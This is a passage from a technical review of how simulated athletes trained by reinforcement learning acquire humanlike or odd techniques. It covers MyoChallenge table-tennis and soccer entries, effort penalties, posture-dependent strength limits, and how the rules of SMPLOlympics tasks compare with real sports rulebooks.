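With 100 trials each, chance alone could account for the order of the three leaders' success rates. Effort separates them much more clearly. BioSyn finished ahead of LNSGroup with a slightly lower success rate because its muscles worked far less hard. (By the same rule, BioSyn should also have finished ahead of ActingAI. Wang and colleagues recalculated the effort values, so the original ranking may have rested on different ones.)

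An effort of 0.13 corresponds to a typical activation of 36 per cent, and LNSGroup's 0.85 corresponds to 92 per cent. If the figure is right, nearly every muscle in the trunk and arm was close to its maximum for most of the trial, with opposing muscles straining against each other. No person plays table tennis like this, even if the paddle follows a good path. The figures may be unreliable, however, because the soccer winner's effort of 1.3174 is impossible under the printed formula, which cannot exceed 1 when activations lie between 0 and 1. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

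### Where the strokes came from

All three leading table-tennis teams helped their policies with the stroke by using a physical model of the ball's flight to calculate where the paddle should meet the ball, which way it should face and how fast it should move. The policy then had to move the paddle to match.

ActingAI's policy, trained with PPO, did not control the muscles directly. It chose 32 targets, 30 for the joints of the arm and trunk and two for the pelvis. A fixed formula converted the joint targets into a target length $l^*$ for each muscle, and then into a desired tension:

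$$F^* = \mathrm{clip}\left(F_{\max}\,\frac{K_p\,(l - l^*) + K_d\,\dot l}{\Delta l},\ 0,\ F_{\max}\right)$$

The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the stiffness and damping, and $\Delta l$ is the muscle's length range. A muscle that is too long pulls, while one that is too short does nothing, because muscles cannot push. The winning entry thus uses joint targets, as motor-driven athletes do, and the muscles act to reach them. The formula also determines which of the many possible muscle combinations produces a movement, so the policy does not have to learn that choice.

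Zhao and colleagues tested the value of this layer in a similar single-return task, with five training runs per method:

| Method | What the policy chooses | Balls hit | Successful returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle-PPO | Activation of every muscle | 76.4% | 43.0% |
| DynSyn | Commands to groups of muscles | 84.5% | 62.6% |
| Muscle-PD | Target length of every muscle | 90.5% | 72.9% |
| Diff-Muscle | Target angles of the joints | 95.1% | 80.3% |

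Direct control of the muscles was the least successful method and used more effort than Diff-Muscle. On Zhao and colleagues' effort measure, which differs from the competition's, direct control scored 0.035 and Diff-Muscle 0.0278, corresponding to typical activations of about 58 and 46 per cent. The researchers attribute Diff-Muscle's lower effort mainly to a low value of $K_p$, a setting they chose themselves.

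The planner's help mattered even more. Without it, the policy hardly ever touched the ball. When the planner supplied only the position of the ball at impact, the policy learned to hit nearly every ball but returned only about 40 per cent. The planner also had to supply the angle and speed of the paddle, because a realistic arm does not by itself lead training to a realistic swing.

ActingAI's reward also specified the grip. The policy earned reward for keeping the paddle in its starting position and orientation relative to the hand, and for keeping the fingertips close to the palm. Other terms rewarded reaching the planned position, matching the planned angle and speed, hitting the ball and landing it near the centre of the opponent's side. None concerned trunk posture, the elbow's path or the backswing.

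LNSGroup added a reward for an upright trunk to prevent "spine collapse" in the model, whose spine has 210 muscles. The team also trained separate forehand and backhand policies, with the choice between them depending on the incoming ball, because a single policy for both strokes had proved unreliable. The player's familiar division between forehand and backhand therefore came from its designers.

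BioSyn divided its network into parts for the hand, arm, trunk and pelvis, and varied related muscles together during exploration. It was the only one of the three to report a curriculum for its winning entry, in which the simulator served more of the balls the policy tended to miss later in training. This improved weak returns without favouring any particular way of playing the ball.

Zhao and colleagues report that their player adopted "appropriate striking postures" for difficult balls, but they did not measure how closely it resembled human players. They also trained two such players to rally with each other, and the rallies lasted up to 14 exchanges. To keep the rally going, they rewarded each player for returning the ball where the other could reach it, whereas a competitor would try to hit it out of the opponent's reach.

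### A slow walk and a small kick

Servette MyoClub was the only team to score in the second phase of the soccer track. It was also the only leading team in either track that used recordings of people. When the team tried to train the kick from scratch with PPO, the player could not learn to balance, walk and kick at once, and it never scored.

The successful policy started from KINESIS, a muscle controller that had learned to imitate 1.8 hours of human locomotion. The team first trained it to walk to a target, then put the target at the ball and changed the reward to

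$$r = \begin{cases} v_x & \text{if } v_x \ge 0.01 \text{ and } v_x \ge |v_y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_x$ is the ball's speed towards the goal and $v_y$ its sideways speed, in metres a second. Any ball moving within 45 degrees of straight ahead earned its forward speed as reward. Like the table-tennis rewards, this one had no term for the leg swing or the part of the foot that met the ball.

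The resulting policy scored in about 25 per cent of trials. It relied on information in a format that the competition did not provide, so the team trained a second policy to reproduce its muscle commands using the official format. This second policy scored in 34 per cent of trials. Further training with PPO reduced energy use but did not raise the scoring rate. The team suggests that the policy could not aim well because it had no information about the goalkeeper, although the organisers list the goalkeeper's position among the available observations.

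Wang and colleagues describe the winning player's approach as slow and its kick as small. They criticize the player for lacking features of a human kick, in which the parts of the body accelerate in sequence and muscles and tendons stretch before they shorten. They report no exploited rule or bizarre movement like the golf shot with the pelvis.

The competition's rules help to explain the slow approach. If the ball lies 11 metres from the goal, as in a real penalty, and the player takes six seconds to reach it, an unobstructed ball needs an average speed of only 2.75 metres a second to arrive within the ten-second limit. The rules do not explain the small kick as easily, because a goalkeeper moving at 3.5 to 5.5 metres a second has a good chance of stopping a slow ball. The training reward also increased with the ball's speed. More likely, the kick was small because it was hard to train a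 walking controller to kick powerfully. The human recordings contained locomotion but no kicks, so the controller had to learn to kick from the reward.

The team's later analysis shows that muscle control is hard to simplify. Fifty patterns of muscle activity accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the policy's commands, but when the team restricted the policy to its main patterns, it needed at least 120 to keep 95 per cent of its performance. Patterns that account for little of the variation can therefore still affect whether the kick works.

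### The same reward with different actuators

MyoChallenge had no version of either task with joint motors, so its results cannot isolate the effect of muscles. Wochner and colleagues tested this more directly by training simulated arms and bodies with muscles and with torque motors, using the same reward for both. Muscles made learning faster and more reliable in tasks that required stability, such as squatting and precise reaching. Motors did better at hitting a ball and jumping for height, because these tasks required one fast, strong movement and little control afterwards. The study measured learning and resistance to disturbances, but not how humanlike the movements were.

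*Learning to Control Emulated Muscles in Real Robots* (2024) offers evidence that changing only the actuators can change the gait, although in a four-legged robot. The reward covered only forward speed and smooth commands. With muscle-like actuators, the simulated robot lifted its feet and learned a regular gait that looked more like an animal's. With torque motors, it walked with its legs stretched almost to their limits, and with spring-and-damper controllers, it nearly dragged its feet.

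Giving simulated human bodies muscles has not been enough to make them move naturally. Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Exciting Action*, note that reinforcement learning on muscle models often fails to produce human-like walking because a suitable reward is hard to design. They obtained natural-looking walking and running on a body with 92 muscles by imitating a few human demonstrations. *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards* (2024) used no demonstrations but relied on energy rewards and a carefully chosen starting posture. Its simulated person still landed on the front of the foot and did not swing its arms.

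A body also does not necessarily need muscles to move naturally. In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (2019), joint motors with learned torque limits and a learned energy penalty produced movements about as natural as those of a full muscle model. The movements were also more human-like than those produced by motors with constant limits. Much of the benefit of muscles may therefore come from their force limits and energy use, which designers can also imitate with motors.

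The MyoChallenge results suggest the same thing. Agents with realistic anatomy did not learn a penalty kick from scratch, and the successful table-tennis agents depended on planned paddle movements and detailed rewards. But the competition is a poor test of the finished techniques. The table-tennis model had no legs and the football model had no arms, so the results can't show whether muscles would lead to human footwork or to using the arms for balance. The organisers also scored only success and effort, and did not compare the movements with those of real players.

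## Effort costs and strength limits without human motion data

Designers can give a motor-driven body the force limits and energy use of muscle without modelling muscles or recording people. Whether this makes its technique look human depends on why agents adopt odd techniques. There are four likely causes: many movements may earn the same task reward, effort may carry little or no penalty, the joints may be stronger than human joints, and the agent may keep whichever movement happens to earn reward early in training. The sports experiments usually change several of these at once, so the clearest evidence comes from simpler skills such as walking, running, getting up and jumping from a crouch.

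### Different gaits with the same score

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a humanoid with 21 motorised joint axes to cross gaps, climb or jump hurdles and run around walls. The reward at each step was

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u \rVert^2 + 0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed, $y$ the distance from the middle of the track and $u$ the list of motor commands. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 metres a second. The formula has no term for posture, stride or arm movement, and its penalty for effort is small. If each command runs from −1 to 1, using all 21 motors at full power subtracts 0.42 points a step, about a tenth of the reward for running at 4 metres a second.

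The humanoids learned to cross the obstacles, some with attractive gaits and others with what Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory" ones. The gaits varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Some of these runs also learned more slowly or ended with a lower score, which suggests that they got stuck on a poor solution. Others produced different gaits but scored about the same, which is direct evidence that the reward does not determine the technique.

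Arms are especially free to vary. In *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues trained a walking humanoid without any target for its arms. The arm movements changed from run to run, which the researchers attribute to the arms being light and having little effect on the rest of the body. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) found that their humanoid let its arms hang when it walked but swung them when it ran, to counter the rotation caused by its legs. A human feature can therefore appear without human data if it helps the body move better.

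A poorly chosen measure of success gives a character even more freedom to move unnaturally. In *Synthesizing Get-Up Motions for Physics-based Characters*, Frezzato, Tangri and Andrews (2022) at first gave their character a target height for its centre of mass, and it often raised its arms to reach the target. Their finished system, which also uses human poses, measures height at the base of the neck instead, so raising an arm doesn't help.

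### Why free effort favours full force

Trained policies often switch between the largest possible action in one direction and the largest in the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a result from control theory. Take a single motor command $a$ between −1 and 1, and assume that the motor's effect on the body's motion is proportional to the command. Over a very short time, the best command is the one that maximises

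$$b\,a - c(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of effort. The number $b$ combines how strongly the motor affects the body at that moment with how much the change will add to later reward. The best command depends on the form of the cost:

| Cost of effort | Best command | If $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full force in whichever direction helps | 1 |
| $\lvert a \rvert$ | Full force if $\lvert b \rvert$ is above 1, otherwise nothing | 0 |
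| $a^2$ | $b/2$, up to full force | 0.3 |

Without a penalty on effort, the best policy uses full force even when the benefit is tiny. Only a squared penalty makes force increase gradually with the benefit. The same applies to the target angles in *SMPLOlympics*, because a joint's torque grows in proportion to its target until the torque reaches its limit.

Seyde and colleagues tested how far trained policies depend on extreme actions. They replaced the usual bell curve of possible actions with a choice between the two extremes. The restricted policies generally scored about as well as ordinary ones, with PPO and three other algorithms. To test whether this was only because extreme actions explore more widely, the researchers also trained new policies to copy the actions of a finished ordinary policy. Copies limited to the extremes did about as well as unrestricted copies on every task but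 one.

The humanoid was the exception. Its reward already included an effort cost, and a body with many joints may also need finer control to keep its balance. The experiments therefore support the theory better for simple walkers and four-legged bodies than for simulated athletes. Extreme commands also don't always produce movement that looks extreme, because inertia smooths out rapid changes in force.

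Effort costs reduced the switching. Seyde and colleagues tried one penalty on the size of each action and another on the change from the previous action. A four-legged robot trained with these penalties used smaller, smoother actions, but scored lower on the original running task and coped only slightly better with disturbances.

### Walking when effort is expensive

Yu and colleagues wanted a penalty high enough to change the gait. Their reward had the form

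$$r = w_v E_v + E_u + w_l E_l + E_a - w_e \lVert a \rVert$$

The first three terms penalise missing the target speed, tilting the torso and drifting sideways. $E_a$ is a fixed reward for staying up, and the last term penalises the joint torques $a$. Designers usually keep the weight $w_e$ low because a high value interferes with learning. In a test on a simplified two-legged body, policies trained with PPO alone typically stood still or fell slowly when $w_e$ was 0.4, and walked jerkily with high torques when it was 0.1.

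To keep the high penalty, Yu and colleagues gave the learner temporary support. An invisible spring at the pelvis kept the body from falling sideways, and a second force pushed it towards the target speed. Both forces weakened in steps during training until they were gone. In an earlier version, they had instead placed two walls close on either side of the body and moved them apart as training went on. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap grew, and eventually fell.

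Yu and colleagues also added a penalty for asymmetry. Let $\pi(s)$ be the policy's average action in state $s$, and let $\Psi_o$ and $\Psi_a$ swap left and right in states and actions. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum_i \left\lVert \pi(s_i) - \Psi_a\big(\pi(\Psi_o(s_i))\big) \right\rVert^2$$

The symmetry term is zero if the policy always responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action. It is added to the loss that PPO minimises, not to the reward, so symmetry can be measured without waiting for a whole stride. The table gives the average size of the torques and an index of how much the average torques differ between the two legs, and lower is better for both.

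| Task | Training | Torque | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged body, walking | Support and symmetry penalty | 2.01 | 0.015 |
| | Support only | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| | PPO alone, low effort penalty | 5.96 | 0.042 |
| Two-legged body, running | Support and symmetry penalty | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| | Support only | 6.05 | 0.498 |
| Full humanoid, walking | Support and symmetry penalty | 6.20 | 0.008 |
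| | Support only | 7.84 | 0.069 |
| Full humanoid, running | Support and symmetry penalty | 17.10 | 0.014 |
| | Support only | 18.56 | 0.039 |

Removing the symmetry penalty raised the torques by 9 to 48 per cent, so the penalty reduced effort and also made the gait more even. But symmetry alone does not make a gait look natural. The jerky walk in the third row scores as more symmetrical than the walk trained with support only, because the index compares average torques, not their timing.

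The penalty would also do little for many sports. A walker meets roughly the mirrored situation half a stride later, so the penalty links the two halves of the stride. But a javelin thrower that always holds the javelin in its right hand never meets the mirrored situation, so the policy could satisfy the penalty by learning a mirrored left-handed throw without changing its right-handed one. For the same reason, the method can handle uneven tasks. When Yu and colleagues put a 10-kilogram object in the humanoid's right hand, it learned an asymmetrical walk that compensated for the weight.

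*Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model* (2024) uses a similar symmetry penalty and applies it to the value function too. It also locks the less important joints, such as those in the arms and waist, at the start of training and gradually increases their range. The designers did this to simplify training, but it also keeps the arms out of the first gait that works.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their gaits, though more natural than earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning, did not match the quality of animation based on human recordings.

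### Strength that depends on posture

A fixed torque limit makes a joint equally strong in every posture. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a limit that depends on the angles and speeds of all the joints in the leg. They began with a detailed muscle model, in which $D(a, q, \dot q)$ is the torque that muscle activations $a$ produce at joint angles $q$ and joint speeds $\dot q$. For any torque $\tau$ that a policy requests, they defined the smallest correction that would make it possible for the muscles:

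$$R(q, \dot q, \tau) = \underset{\Delta\tau}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \Delta\tau \rVert \quad \text{such that } \tau - \Delta\tau = D(a, q, \dot q) \text{ for some } 0 \le a \le 1$$

Solving this at every simulation step would take too long, so the researchers solved it in advance for a million random combinations and trained a small network to predict the answer. The simulator then applies $\tau - R$ instead of $\tau$. If the muscles could produce the requested torque, $R$ is zero. Because some muscles cross several joints, the limits also interact. Bending the knee, for example, reduces the torque available at the ankle.

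They tested the limits on a two-dimensional jumper made of a foot, shin, thigh and trunk. It started in a crouch and had to raise its centre of mass as high as possible, with no effort cost. Instead of training a policy, they used a numerical optimiser to search for the best sequence of torques, starting from the same simple guess each time, so random exploration played no part in the result.

| Actuators | Jump height |
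|---|---|
| Motors with a fixed limit of 200 newton-metres | 1.60 m |
| Motors with posture-dependent limits | 1.26 m |
| Muscles | 1.27 m |

The jumper with fixed limits bent its knee and ankle unnaturally far to get a longer push. In one such posture it used 163 newton-metres at the knee, while the nearest torque the muscles could have produced was about 102. People can exert 200 newton-metres at some joints in a favourable position, but the fixed limit was unrealistic because it allowed the jumper the same strength in postures where a person would be weak. SMPLOlympics allows 500 newton-metres at every joint, which leaves much more room for such postures.

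Swinging from a bar and letting go gave a similar result. The goal was to maximise the product of the forward and upward speeds at release, which determines how far the body travels if it lands at the height where it let go. The product was 13.3 with fixed strength limits at the hip, knee and ankle, 6.6 with posture-dependent limits, and 6.9 with simulated muscles. The high value again came from bending and straightening the knee too far.

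Realistic strength limits also changed which gait a policy learned. When Jiang and colleagues trained humanoids to run, those with fixed limits hopped rapidly at every effort weight tested, while those with posture-dependent limits learned to run. Yu and colleagues had earlier found in preliminary tests that greatly increasing leg strength also led to hopping. Excess strength can therefore change the form of a movement as well as its speed or height.

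The learned limits are still an approximation. They leave out tendon stretch and the time a muscle needs to build up force, and they apply only to the legs. A simulated throwing athlete would need similar limits for the trunk, shoulder and arm.

### The Unitree robots in HumanoidOlympics

*HumanoidOlympics* comes closer to testing strength limits on whole athletic tasks, because its Unitree robots have their own torque limits. Besides the H1's high jump and hurdles and the G1's penalty kick, the project page shows the G1 running hurdles, also trained with PPO and without human data. If the SMPL body's strength explains PPO's four-metre jump, the robots should be unable to repeat it.

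The page shows these runs only as videos, without scores or a description of the robots' technique. Even a clear difference in the videos could have several causes, because the robots also differ from the SMPL body in weight, proportions and joints, and their simulation uses shorter time steps.

The designers also left out domain randomization, which varies masses, friction and other conditions during training so that a policy can work on a real robot. The videos therefore do not show that a real H1 could clear a bar. A cleaner test of strength would keep the SMPL body, the reward and the simulator, and change only the torque limit, from 500 newton-metres to human levels.

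### Weakening the body after it has learned

Strength limits and effort costs can remove odd movements, but they also make a first success harder to find. Seyde and colleagues showed this with tasks that gave reward only for success. Without an effort cost, ordinary policies learned to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged body walk. With the cost, they stopped exploring and received no reward, because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid the penalty. Policies restricted to extreme actions still solved these tasks, since they incurred the maximum effort cost whatever they did and gained nothing by trying to stay still.

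Getting up from the floor presents the same difficulty. People usually do it slowly and with modest effort, while simulated bodies trained without human data tend to throw themselves upright. Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Get Up*, report that penalising effort and speed from the start made learning fail. They instead let the body succeed in its own way first, and then took away its strength:

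1. The body starts with torque limits based on documented human values and learns to stand up from any fallen position. A weaker body often gets stuck in some form of kneeling.
2. Once it succeeds reliably, training multiplies all the limits by a factor $\beta$ below 1, and does so again each time the body has adapted. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, for example, the joints would have 60 per cent of their original strength after ten reductions. Training stops when the latest reduction takes too long to master.
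3. A further policy learns to imitate the resulting movement at speeds down to a fifth of the original.

The finished movements were slower and more natural, and the body could pause at many points on the way up without falling. Different training runs produced different ways of getting up, some with separate strategies for lying face up and face down. This suggests that the first successful strategy in a run still influences the final movement, although weakening the body can rule out strategies that need too much force. The variety is not necessarily a fault, since people also get up in many ways, and Tao and colleagues cite a video that demonstrates 52 of them.

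Learning first and refining later also helped in two other cases. Yu and colleagues gradually removed external support rather than reducing strength, and the badminton robot of Cui and colleagues played much better when the style reward was added after it had learned to return the shuttlecock. In all three cases, the requirement that improved the movement would have blocked or seriously harmed learning if it had applied in full from the start.

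### Effort costs in a maximal jump or throw

The main objection to effort costs in sport is that athletes often use all the strength they have. A penalty that makes walking look natural could also make a simulated high jumper jump lower or a javelin thrower throw with less force. Tao and colleagues aimed for weak, slow movement because people get up from the ground that way, but a javelin throw needs strength and speed.

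Some design choices support this concern. Jiang and colleagues left the energy cost out of their maximal jump because saving energy was unimportant there. Yu and colleagues used an effort weight of 0.3 for a walking humanoid and 0.15 for a running one. But when a four-legged body had to run faster, they raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.35 and also increased the reward for staying up. A faster movement does not always need a lower weight, because the effect of a weight depends on the size of the other rewards.

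The SMPLOlympics formulas show how large this effect could be. Suppose a designer added the effort term of Heess and colleagues, $0.02\,\lVert u \rVert^2$, where $u$ lists the share of its torque limit that each of the 69 joint axes uses. Full effort on every axis would then subtract 1.38 points a step. A long jumper earns 30 points for a single step with its body one metre past the line, so the penalty would hardly restrain even an absurd jump. A hurdler running at 9 metres a second earns only 0.3 points a step, so it would lose more than it gained whenever its joints typically used more than 47 per cent of their strength. Standing still might then become a better choice than an ordinary sprint.

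Other evidence suggests that designers can avoid the problem. With posture-dependent limits, the running humanoids of Jiang and colleagues moved almost identically whether the effort cost came from the muscle model or from a simple sum of torques. The researchers conclude that saving energy is less important in very dynamic movements. Even without an effort cost, their maximal jump came close to the muscle-driven one, since realistic strength limits restrain such a movement without a penalty on effort. A narrow penalty can also leave enough power for sport, as the knee-torque penalty did for the soccer robots of Haarnoja and colleagues.

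Another option is to fix the performance and minimise the effort needed to reach it. In a second swinging task, Jiang and colleagues required a release-speed product of 4.0, well below the maximum of 6.6, and minimised effort, so the athlete could not save energy by flying less far. Minimising the sum of torques led the athlete to bend its knees, while minimising a muscle-based measure of effort let the lower legs swing more passively. This approach would suit the high-jump study by Yin and colleagues, because a jumper either clears the bar at its current height or fails. They did not penalise effort, so it remains untested there.

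Human movement only approximately minimizes effort. The running policy of Jiang and colleagues produced hip and ankle torques similar to a person's, but it did not push as hard to straighten the knee early in the stride. Biomechanics research they cite suggests that people bend the knee more, which takes more energy, because the gait that takes the least energy is unstable. An athlete facing uneven ground or an unpredictable ball has good reason to use extra energy for safety, but an effort cost alone would penalize this.

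Researchers still use such penalties in 2026, often alongside human recordings, as Zhang and colleagues did for their tennis robot. In the soccer comparison by Shao and colleagues, the agent trained with PPO had penalties for abrupt actions but no recordings, and it still moved least like the human training clips.

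## What sports rulebooks forbid and simulated tasks allow

Unlike strength limits and effort penalties, which act on the athlete's body, rules determine which results count. Sports bodies have long banned winning techniques that they do not want, and the designers of simulated sports face much the same problem. *SMPLOlympics* closely copies the equipment of real sports, including a table-tennis net 15.25 centimetres high and a javelin 2.7 metres long, but it copies far fewer of the rules about how athletes may use it.

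The table compares the simulated tasks with some real rules from World Athletics, which governs track and field; the R&A, which writes the rules of golf with the United States Golf Association; the International Football Association Board (IFAB); and the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF). The last column covers the odd techniques that PPO produced.

| Event | Rule in real competition | Does SMPLOlympics enforce it? | Would it exclude the odd technique? |
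|---|---|---|---|
| High jump | Take-off from one foot | No | Only if PPO used both feet |
| Long jump | No somersault | No | Probably not |
| Javelin | Throw over the shoulder or upper arm, in an orthodox style | Only in part, through the javelin's direction | Probably, if a judge applied the ban on unorthodox styles |
| Golf | Fair strike with the club head | Only in part, through a two-second limit for club contact | Yes |
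| Penalty kick | No second touch by the kicker before another player touches the ball | No, but a penalty discourages dribbling | No, because PPO never learned to kick |
| Table tennis | One bounce on the player's side before the return | No such condition listed | Unclear, because it depends on when PPO hit the ball |

### Take-offs and throws

The one-foot rule would make PPO's four-metre high jump harder but might not prevent it. The jump seems to require raising a 70-kilogram body by 3.1 metres, which takes about 2,150 joules. If the hip, knee and ankle of one leg straighten through a combined 160 degrees at the full 500 newton-metres, they do at most 1,400 joules of work, compared with 2,800 for two legs. A one-legged jumper could get the rest by converting part of the 1,700 joules from a run-up at 7 metres a second into height. Luo and colleagues do not report whether PPO took off from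 one foot or two.

In the long jump, SMPLOlympics does include one real rule, that the feet must stay behind the jump line. According to World Athletics' *competition rules changes*, until November 2021 a jump failed if the athlete touched the ground beyond the line at take-off, and a strip of plasticine helped officials to decide. Since then, it fails if any part of the take-off shoe breaks the vertical plane of the line. The new version suits a simulator well, because the program only has to compare the positions of the foot and the line.

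A program could detect a somersault almost as easily, by adding up the trunk's rotation during the flight. But Luo and colleagues don't mention a somersault in PPO's 19-metre jump, and a humanoid that can take off fast enough to jump that far doesn't need one.

The javelin rules are harder to translate to simulation. World Athletics requires athletes to hold the javelin by its corded grip, with the little finger closest to the tip, and to throw it over the upper part of the throwing arm. They must not turn their back to the landing area during the approach or throw. According to *Javelin throw*, a guide on the Olympic Games website, javelin bars unorthodox styles, unlike the other throwing events.

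The simulated thrower earns its grip reward through the distance between its right hand and the javelin, with no term for the fingers:

$$r^{\text{grab}} = \exp(-d^2)$$

At a distance of 30 centimetres, this reward is still 91 per cent of its maximum. SMPLOlympics doesn't require a particular grip or a throw over the shoulder. It has no rule against a spinning throw but probably prevents one, because spinning round with the javelin would turn it too far from its default pose and end the episode. A sidearm push with the javelin pointing forwards would be allowed.

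A program can test where the hand passes, but to test whether a style is orthodox it needs a definition of "orthodox". Judges can rely on having seen many throws. The closest equivalent in a simulator is AMP's discriminator, but there an unorthodox throw only loses the style reward, whereas a judge would not measure it at all.

### Contact with the ball

Golf's rule addresses PPO's technique most directly. The R&A's *Preparing for and Making a Stroke; Advice and Help; Caddies* requires the player to strike the ball fairly with the head of the club, with only momentary contact, so a shot with the pelvis breaks the rule however well the ball rolls. In stroke play, a breach adds two penalty strokes to the player's score, but under the two-second limit in SMPLOlympics, the golfer keeps any reward it has already earned.

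The golf rule also covers strokes that SMPLOlympics would count as hits. The R&A gives three examples of forbidden movements:

- a push, such as holing a short putt with the bottom of the club head in a motion like a billiards shot
- a scrape, in which the player pulls the club along the ground towards the body and moves the ball with it
- a scoop, in which the player slides the club under the ball and then lifts it forwards and upwards.

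In the simulation, a golfer that dragged the ball to the target with the club would still earn the full club reward. The hit rates of 99.9 and 100 per cent for PULSE and AMP therefore don't show that either struck the ball fairly. A designer could end the episode when contact lasts too long, but at 60 physics steps a second the shortest contact the simulator can represent is 17 milliseconds, whereas a real club and ball touch for about half a millisecond.

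The R&A describes the basic challenge of golf as controlling the whole club by "freely swinging the club without anchoring it". In SMPLOlympics the club is part of the golfer's arm, so this part of the rule, applied literally, would disqualify every simulated stroke.

Under the IFAB's Laws of the Game, a football penalty taker must kick the ball forwards and must not play it again until another player has touched it. This would stop a player from dribbling to the goal, which the training penalty in SMPLOlympics is also meant to prevent. The real rule is narrower, because the kicker may follow through past the spot after a clean kick, but neither rule would have taught PPO to kick.

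The IFAB rule on double touches also depends partly on intention. Since 2025, a penalty that goes in after the kicker accidentally touches the ball twice has to be retaken. A simulator can count touches, but no program could check a policy for intention, so designers would have to treat all double touches alike.

In table tennis, ITTF rules require a player to let the ball bounce once on their own side before hitting it. The SMPLOlympics reward favours hitting the ball before it bounces, because the player would then receive the higher reward for a return sooner. SMPLOlympics calls PPO's swing inhuman but does not discuss whether the player hit the ball before it bounced. If it did, a bounce rule would have changed the timing of the swing but possibly little else.

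Some odd movements would be legal in real competition. PPO's high bounces over the hurdles break no rule, because hurdlers must go over every hurdle but may jump as high as they like. Basketball players may shoot free throws underhand, as Rick Barry did throughout his successful professional career.

### The flop, the somersault and the spinning javelin

Athletics officials have several times had to decide whether to allow an unfamiliar technique. At the 1932 Olympics, judges placed Babe Didrikson second in the high jump because her head had crossed the bar before her body, which was then against the rules. Officials later dropped that restriction. Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title by jumping 2.24 metres, going over the bar backwards and head first. He looked very strange beside opponents who used the straddle, but his jump was legal because the rules required little more than taking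 off from one foot and clearing the bar.

Foam landing areas had made it reasonably safe to land on the back, and other jumpers copied Fosbury, but the change took years. Vladimir Yashchenko still set a world record with the straddle in 1978, a decade after Fosbury's win.

The somersault long jump also had a sound mechanical basis. At take-off, the planted foot stops while the upper body keeps moving, which tips the jumper forwards. Long jumpers normally counter this rotation by circling their arms and legs in the air. In 1974 Tuariki Delamere, a New Zealander competing in American college athletics, instead used the rotation to turn a forward somersault before landing. The international federation banned the technique soon afterwards because of the risk of injury.

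In 1956, Félix Erausquin and other Spanish throwers introduced a spinning javelin throw adapted from a Basque sport in which competitors throw a heavy bar. The thrower turned like a discus thrower and let the javelin slide out through a slippery hand. Some throws exceeded the world record, but their direction was hard to control, which endangered officials and spectators. The federation banned this technique as well. Shot-putters adopted a spin in the 1970s, and it remains legal.

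The federation banned both techniques mainly because it considered them dangerous, a concern that does not apply to a simulated athlete. Looking strange was not enough for a ban, since the flop and the spinning shot put also looked strange and were allowed.

Rule-makers also tend to act after somebody has found a gap in the rules, much as Luo and colleagues added a penalty for dribbling. Sports bodies still revise their rules often. World Athletics' *Technical information related to the organisation of competitions* lists 14 sets of amendments between May 2023 and July 2026.

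### Fault in the task or discovery

Luo and colleagues give some support to two opposing views of unfamiliar techniques. In their review of earlier work, they complain that without human demonstrations, behaviour in simulated benchmarks can look "erratic, nonhuman-like, and inefficient". On this view, a strange technique is evidence of a mistake in the task's design, such as a missing rule, joints that are too strong or a reward for the wrong quantity. A golfer that uses its pelvis, for example, is exploiting a gap in the scoring, which contributes nothing to golf.

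Yet the same paper lists the "discovery of new sports techniques" among the project's possible benefits. The high jump is the best argument for taking this seriously. If researchers in 1960 had trained AMP on recordings of the best high jumpers, its discriminator would probably have given the flop a low score. Coaches who judged technique by its appearance would have made the same mistake. A search that ignores appearance can at least include movements that no athlete has thought of or dared to attempt.

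The two views agree that a technique is no discovery for athletes if it needs twice the strength of a human leg or works because the simulator handles contact crudely, though it may still be useful in animation. They disagree about movements that a person could perform within the rules but that nobody does. The deciding test for these is whether an athlete can learn the movement safely and gain from it, and a simulation can only suggest movements to try.

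So far, the high-jump results offer little support for the hope that simulation will reveal new techniques athletes could use. PPO's jump requires more strength than humans have, while PULSE and the most successful jumper from Yin and colleagues both used the flop, which athletes already knew. Athletes may already have found the best method. The human data in both systems may also have favoured jumps close to known ones.

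A designer who wants new techniques therefore has a reason to use human recordings sparingly. But PULSE produced the Fosbury flop without any recordings of high jumpers, so a motion prior does not limit an agent to the complete techniques in the prior's training recordings.

### Limits that no rulebook needs to state

World Athletics doesn't limit how fast a high jumper may leave the ground, because human legs already limit it. Every rulebook is written for athletes with such physical limits, so a designer who copied the written rules into a simulator would leave those limits out.

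Strength is the clearest example, and the javelin rules protect it as part of the contest. According to *Javelin throw*, athletes may not wear a glove on the throwing hand or tape two or more fingers together, and judges check any tape before the competition. The simulated thrower needs neither aid. If one of its finger joints could exert the full 500 newton-metres, then at a distance of 5 centimetres it would press with 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car.

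A high jumper may have to clear several bars before reaching a winning height, and a tennis player may need to use the same stroke for hours, so both have good reason to avoid techniques that exhaust them early. SMPLOlympics evaluates its policies on separate trials, and the simulated muscles and joints do not tire. An agent can therefore use a movement that takes a great deal of energy every time. Requiring it to complete a full competition would not change this unless its body also lost strength as it worked.

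Pain and fear of injury keep human athletes from making some movements that no official would think of banning. If PPO's long jumper covers 19 metres in a single flight, it lands at nearly 50 kilometres an hour. A person who landed upright at that speed would probably break both legs. A hard landing doesn't reduce the simulated jumper's reward unless it falls. A designer could add a limit on impact forces, but no sports rulebook specifies one.

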